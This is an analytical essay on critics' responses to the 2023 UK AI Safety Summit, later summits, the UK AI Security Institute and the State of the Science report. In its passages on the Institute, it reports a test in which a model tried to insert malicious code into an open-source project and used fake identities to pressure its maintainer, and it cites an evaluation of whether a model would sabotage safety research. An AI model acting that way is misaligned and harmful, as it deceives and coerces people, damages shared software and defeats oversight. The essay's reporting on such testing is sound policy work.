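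Hawes and Hall (2023), in *After the Summit*, found it "not obvious" that cooperation on long-term risks had held back cooperation on near-term ones, which was already under way elsewhere. Biden's executive order, for example, set reporting duties for frontier developers but also dealt with AI in housing, policing, healthcare and the labour market. Nolan and Maryam praised it for covering these areas.

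The AI Act's timetable seems to support the critics more, since the EU postponed the rules for high-risk uses while those for general-purpose models went ahead. But the delay was partly due to unfinished technical standards, and it is not by itself evidence that concern about frontier AI was a cause.

### Who was missing from the summit

Critics who disagreed about whether the summit distracted from existing harms could still agree that the government had invited the wrong mix of people. Hawes and Hall, who considered the summit a success in many ways, wrote that this complaint was "more difficult to disagree with". Kate Bell, the TUC's assistant general secretary, said that it "shouldn't just be tech bros and politicians" who shape the future of AI. Her colleague Mary Towers explained what unions could have contributed, describing software that takes over a manager's work, from recruitment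 to assessing performance, and can push the pace of work to unsustainable levels. Towers wanted employers and unions to govern such systems together through collective agreements, but the Declaration contains no similar proposal.

The organisers said they wanted "a small and focused discussion" of about 100 people, and Clifford blamed the size of the venue, according to Verdict's *Workers most affected by AI will be marginalised by UK summit*. The government said its events before the summit were the place for wider views. These reasons don't explain the balance of the guest list. A small venue is a reason to invite fewer organisations of every kind, but the list included 40 companies and related organisations and no trade unions.

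Nolan and Maryam went further and wrote that no human rights groups attended the summit. Whether that is true depends on what counts as a human rights group, since the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, was there. The communiqué's signatories were more careful, describing themselves as "a limited few" who could not speak for all the communities that AI affects. They asked for more voices from outside the Global North.

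The governments of Brazil, India, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were all parties to the Declaration, so the complaint was mainly about people rather than states. Caitlin Bentley of King's College London told the Science Media Centre that national priorities often overshadow the needs of people at risk of marginalisation. Chinasa Okolo, a fellow at the Brookings Institution who attended the summit and signed the communiqué, told Scientific American that the main discussions left out the harms to data labellers, the workers who sort and tag the material from which models learn. Davies and Birtwistle had noted that poor working conditions in the AI supply chain mostly affect low-paid workers in the Global South.

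Marietje Schaake of Stanford University, another signatory, told Scientific American that policymaking should be independent and "not an opportunity for capture by companies". The magazine's own example of such capture was the phrase "frontier AI", which resembles the name of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The government acknowledged that its definition drew partly on those of "corporate actors". Davies and Birtwistle said the wording could matter because some people in the industry claimed that no AI model then in use counted as frontier. On that reading, rules for frontier AI would have applied to nothing on the market. The Declaration's definition avoids this problem by including models that match the most advanced ones of the day.

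A shared vocabulary and a long list of corporate guests are evidence that companies had access, but do not prove that they got the outcome they wanted. Hawes and Hall thought it reasonable to suspect that large technology companies had influenced the focus on long-term risk, since they have a record of playing down known risks and heading off regulation. The Declaration suited companies well if they wanted governments to leave existing products alone, but it would also have suited a British government that had already decided not to legislate.

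### How critics judged the later summits

MacCarthy (2025) wrote in *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* that the Seoul summit of May 2024 kept the emphasis on safety "to the exclusion of almost all other AI concerns".

The agendas in Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026 were wider. Paris is a useful test of the distraction claim because several signatories of the open letter or the communiqué also judged that summit. Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review* lists five streams of work there, including public service AI and the future of work. Unions were no longer shut out. Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025) reports that Christy Hoffman, the head of UNI Global Union, which had signed the 2023 letter, spoke at the summit about the many millions of workers AI might displace within five years.

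In *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, the academics Tasioulas, Cofone and Green welcomed the move from existential threats to human rights, sustainability and work. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, hoped the Paris summit would push existential risk aside permanently, but feared governments might downgrade algorithmic bias too.

Most of the 2023 critics were still disappointed. Before the Paris summit, Amnesty International's *France AI Action Summit must center enforceable regulation to AI driven harms* (2025) called civil society's part in the main programme "wholly inadequate". Access Now, a digital rights group that had signed the open letter, attended. In *AI Action Summit*, it praised the final statement's intentions but found no tangible action in it, and complained that France had invited few civil society groups, especially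 from the global majority. ARTICLE 19, another signatory, used *In the rush to embrace AI, do not sacrifice human rights* to object to a shift towards deregulation. Most surprisingly, the Ada Lovelace Institute, which had signed the communiqué, warned that the Paris agenda lacked the "safety commitments of previous summits", as UKTN reported in *Paris AI summit declaration 'not strong enough' says Lovelace Institute* (2025).

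People who worried about extreme risks were angrier. In the news report *AI regulation takes backseat Paris summit*, Tegmark called the Paris summit "a real belly-flop" and said, "It almost felt like they were trying to undo Bletchley." His institute urged countries not to sign the statement, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*.

Present-day harms did not come to the fore at the Paris summit, although they should have if attention to frontier risk had been crowding them out. RUSI found that the organisers dismissed existential risk as science fiction, yet discussion of current harms was "also notably muted". A draft of the final statement, which Transformer's *Leaked* published beforehand, proposed little more on jobs and energy use than observatories to study them. Much of the attention previously given to safety went to promoting investment instead.

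One summit cannot disprove the claim that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms, particularly as Donald Trump had returned to office three weeks earlier. RUSI cites a report in The Times that the United States had insisted that the summit's statement not mention existential risk or AI's environmental impact. Neither the United States nor Britain signed the final statement.

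## Responses to the AI Safety Institute and the State of the Science report

Unlike the Declaration, the UK AI Safety Institute had its own staff and money. It took over the research team of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government had announced in April 2023 and backed with £100 million. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave it the job of testing advanced AI systems, doing basic research on AI safety, and sharing information with companies, other governments and the public. The first tests would probably cover how much a model could help criminals and weapon makers, its effects on society such as bias and discrimination, the strength of its safeguards, and abilities that might let it escape human control.

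The founding paper described the Institute as "not a regulator", with no say over whether a company released a model and no role in certifying systems as safe. The Institute could not compel companies to share their models. Companies had promised access to the Taskforce, but the government said only that it would seek the same for the Institute. A company could therefore refuse a test, or release a model after a test had shown it to be dangerous.

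### Why experts welcomed the Institute

In the University of Oxford's *Expert comment*, Trager listed the new British and American safety institutes among the summit's "concrete outcomes". Marc de Kamps, a computer scientist at the University of Leeds, told the Science Media Centre that the British institute could be "a very positive step" if it monitored developments abroad and helped start a broad discussion of AI's effects on society. He did not mind that it could not forbid anything. He thought a moratorium on risky AI would be impossible to enforce and that the government was right not to put any research off limits.

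Heba Sailem of King's College London focused more on computing power. Universities cannot train models at anything like the scale companies can, and she saw the Institute as a first step towards public infrastructure that would make effective regulation possible. The Institute's founding paper promised it priority access to Britain's new research supercomputers.

The Center for AI Safety cited the Collingridge dilemma to explain its welcome. Governments need time to learn about a new technology before they regulate it, but in the meantime the technology spreads and becomes harder to control. A public body that tests models early should help governments learn faster. This is useful only if the body can access the models and someone with legal powers acts on the results.

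### Whether it was ready in time

Rogoyski called the British and American institutes "a sensible step forward" but feared that by the time they knew how to operate, "the world of AI will have already moved on".

He was too pessimistic, at least about setting up the Institute. When its chair, Ian Hogarth, arrived in Whitehall in June 2023, the science department employed one AI researcher. Within a year there were more than 30 technical researchers, according to the Institute's progress reports (AISI, 2024). Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) describes it as the only well-resourced institute of its kind. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that by May 2026 it had about 100 employees, who had found major safety gaps in every leading model they tested. A month earlier they had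 shown that Anthropic's Claude Mythos could exploit security weaknesses, and the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said that many countries now wanted to learn from them (Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026)).

Rogoyski was more accurate about the speed of AI. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a July test in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The developers' misuse filters were switched off for the test, which they allow only for trusted testers, but the Institute admitted that it had no monitoring designed to watch the test live and had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved.

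In 2023, Alex Connock of Oxford's Saïd Business School thought the institutes could partly contain bad actors by checking new models, but that this would be hard once people could adapt and run such models on a laptop. AISI's later measurements support his concern. In 2026 it found that leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, matched the hacking abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Testing a closed model before release therefore leaves less time than it used to before open-weight models catch up.

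In November 2026 the Institute warned the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in a letter that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for much more capable systems. The Institute was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee them. Burnham read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

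### Whether companies gave it access

The first assessment of the AI Safety Institute was critical. Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic had agreed to let it test their latest models before release, but the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (May 2024) cited press reports that three of the four had failed to do so. Even when a company cooperated, testers could usually only prompt the model and study its answers, without seeing its training data. The company could also change the model afterwards, so the public might use a different version from the one tested.

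Access later improved a good deal. Souly, Kirk and colleagues, in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 would sabotage safety research when working as a coding assistant inside an AI company, and found no confirmed sabotage. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the Institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-release tests. The voluntary system was working better than the Ada Lovelace Institute had expected, at least while the companies and their own government were willing.

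In July 2026, researchers from the Oxford Martin School, including Trager, warned MPs that this might not last. A Commons committee published a similar warning the next day, saying that Britain might not be able to count "even on its allies" (Oxford Martin School, *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access*, 2026). Two months later, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the Institute to make sure that American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, noted that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month.

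The Trump administration reversed the request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which cited the Telegraph. The interruption lasted only 17 days, but new models now come out every few weeks, and the Institute had no legal means of ending it. Most critics in 2023 had worried that companies would refuse access, but few seem to have considered that a foreign government might ask them to.

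In 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute proposed powers to compel access to models and their training data, and to block the release of unsafe models. It compared the existing arrangement to testing a new drug by the manufacturer's own standards, with no regulator able to refuse approval. It also admitted that proper regulation would probably cost more than £100 million a year, and suggested that industry might have to pay through fees or levies. In July 2026 it praised the AI Safety Institute's "world-class technical capacity" but still wanted a separate regulator with powers over access and release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

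A parliamentary committee has since come to agree with much of this. *Guardrails for growth*, published by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, calls the Institute's work "invaluable" but lists the lack of statutory access to models among ten gaps in British law. In October, the government had already proposed a clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms (Smith, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, 2026). Such a power would be difficult to enforce against a company with no British offices, particularly if the US government objected.

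### Testing in real settings and independence from industry

The communiqué of 1 November demanded that any new institute examine AI where people actually use it, be independent of industry, and not let research delay action on problems that governments already knew how to solve.

The first demand from the Ada Lovelace Institute and its fellow signatories reflected a belief that laboratory tests alone can't establish whether AI is safe. A benefits office that follows a model's advice without question can do harm even if the model performs well in tests. The signatories also wanted researchers to ask whether AI was the right tool for the job. The AI Safety Institute's founding paper partly addressed these concerns. It set out plans to study bias, privacy and discrimination, partly after systems were released, using incident reports and data on how people used them.

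Six months later the Ada Lovelace Institute found that the AI Safety Institute was mainly testing general models such as GPT-4, which reveals little about the safety of a product built on one. It also found that the methods were particularly bad at detecting effects on minority groups. The Ada Lovelace Institute's longer study that July, *Under the radar?* (2024), drew on interviews with developers, testers and academics. It concluded that such evaluations are useful but cannot establish on their own that a product is safe, according to IT Pro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute*.

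On 14 February 2025 the government renamed the body the AI Security Institute. It also narrowed the remit in one respect, announcing that the Institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected that this cut bias out of its work and would leave a range of harms unaddressed. The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) says the new name reflected a broader mandate covering both safety and security, but the founding paper had already included both.

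The Institute still does some work on social questions. For example, it ran large experiments on how chatbots persuade people, and published them in *Science*. But its blog posts from late October 2026 are about biological models and the July incident, and it is best known for its work on hacking, weapons and loss of control. Campaigners who wanted a public body to investigate automated decisions about dismissal or welfare did not get one.

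The demand for independence is harder to assess. Sunak had said that companies should not "mark their own homework", and the communiqué's signatories used almost the same words. Lulu Shi doubted that Sunak meant it, because the government was working closely with large technology companies and he had held a friendly public interview with Elon Musk after the summit.

Government funding makes the Institute more independent than a tester paid by the companies. It still works closely with them. It reports the faults it finds to the developers, who try to fix them, and it has signed a research agreement with Google DeepMind. There is no sign that these ties have softened its findings. Its report on the July incident describes deception by an Anthropic model in embarrassing detail. But the companies still set the terms of access, although the signatories had asked for access "on terms that are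 established by regulators and researchers".

### How far the report resembles the IPCC

Trager and the Center for AI Safety both compared the planned State of the Science report to the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that summarises climate research for governments. The report and the IPCC have similar tasks. Under the British plan, Bengio and a group of leading academics would summarise existing research and identify priorities for further research, without recommending policies. The IPCC also leaves policy choices to governments.

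The IPCC takes six or seven years to complete a full assessment. An assessment of AI models that took that long would be mostly obsolete by publication. Trager thought the AI report would have to be faster to succeed, and was happy that Bengio appreciated the urgency. The report has been faster. An interim version appeared in May 2024, days before the Seoul summit, and the first full edition, the work of 96 experts, followed on 29 January 2025. An update in October 2025 covered reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and new evidence on how hard AI systems are to monitor and control. The second full edition came out on 3 February 2026, before the New Delhi summit.

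The State of the Science report has a weaker mandate than the IPCC. Governments run the IPCC as a permanent body, and its assessments inform negotiations under a global climate treaty. The AI report began as a British government commission, with its secretariat in the Institute, and there is no global AI treaty for it to inform.

Governments also approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line. This is slow and can dilute the wording, but it makes the summaries hard for those governments to dispute later. The British plan gave countries seats on an advisory panel but did not mention line-by-line approval. In *King's researchers comment on the outcomes of the UK AI Safety Summit* (2023), Raquel Iniesta, a statistician at King's College London, welcomed the idea of a panel free from political interference. That freedom probably helped the writers to publish quickly, but it also gave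 governments less of a stake in the result. Thirty countries, the UN and the EU backed the January 2025 edition, but the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, withheld its support from the 2026 edition.

The choice of Bengio as chair was warmly received. Jared Tanner, a mathematician at Oxford, thought he would give the report "the accuracy, technical sophistication, and trust that it needs". Bengio was not neutral about the extreme risks, since he had helped convene the Ditchley meeting a few weeks earlier, so a sceptic might have expected the report to be mostly about extinction.

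### What the report came to cover

The report was broad from the start, and present-day harms have a substantial place in it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI Recommendations for the AI Action Summit* (2025), the interim version covered deepfakes, scams and bias as well as biological weapons and loss of control. The January 2025 edition also covered jobs, the environment and the reliability of information. It discussed the harm that sexualised deepfakes do to women and children, and the danger of depending on a few large companies for AI models.

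The report covers only the harms of general-purpose AI, so Simperl's complaint about the neglect of older systems applies to it as well. It leaves out programs built only to score welfare claims or predict crime. The founding paper justified the focus on advanced AI as complementing other international work. That focus is sensible for a scientific review, but someone who relied on the report alone would get an incomplete picture of the harm AI does.

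The Future of Life Institute (FLI) welcomed the report's January edition as a sign of growing international coordination, but wanted more discussion of extreme risks. It asked the organisers of the Paris summit to add a session in which independent experts would discuss how likely a loss of control over AI was. It also wanted the national safety institutes to publish findings every quarter so that the report could include newer evidence.

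### Whether more research delayed regulation

The demand that governments regulate without waiting for more research applied to both the institute and the report. In the institute's founding paper, the government called a better understanding of advanced AI "the first step", which would "then inform our regulatory framework". Mercedes Bunz of King's College London found it strange that Sunak thought it "hard to regulate something" one does not fully understand, because British public bodies were already using AI in policing, welfare and migration, often without much transparency. Mittelstadt's complaint that research was being ignored also supported acting without delay.

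Helen Margetts of the Oxford Internet Institute, who attended the summit's first day, had a good reply on extreme risks. She argued in *Professor Helen Margetts shares her insights on the AI Safety Summit* (2023) that researchers need to study how likely existential risk is, whatever people think of it, as they had done for earlier controversial technologies. The January 2025 edition of the report calls the difficulty an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act before the evidence is clear may adopt useless rules, while those that wait may be too late to prevent the harm.

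This dilemma is a reason for caution about systems that nobody has built yet, but a poor reason for delay when people are already being hurt. On existing harms, the critics have been proved largely right about Britain. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026) described the law as "patchy and confused". The committee had heard about tools that profile prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect ethnic minorities, and others that flag workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. No single body coordinates the regulators, and some victims have no way to get redress.

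It is less clear that the research caused the delay. Sunak opposed early legislation anyway, and the need for more study gave him a respectable reason. The EU legislated while the same research was under way, and the European Commission then brought in Bengio to help draft the code of practice for general-purpose models under the AI Act.
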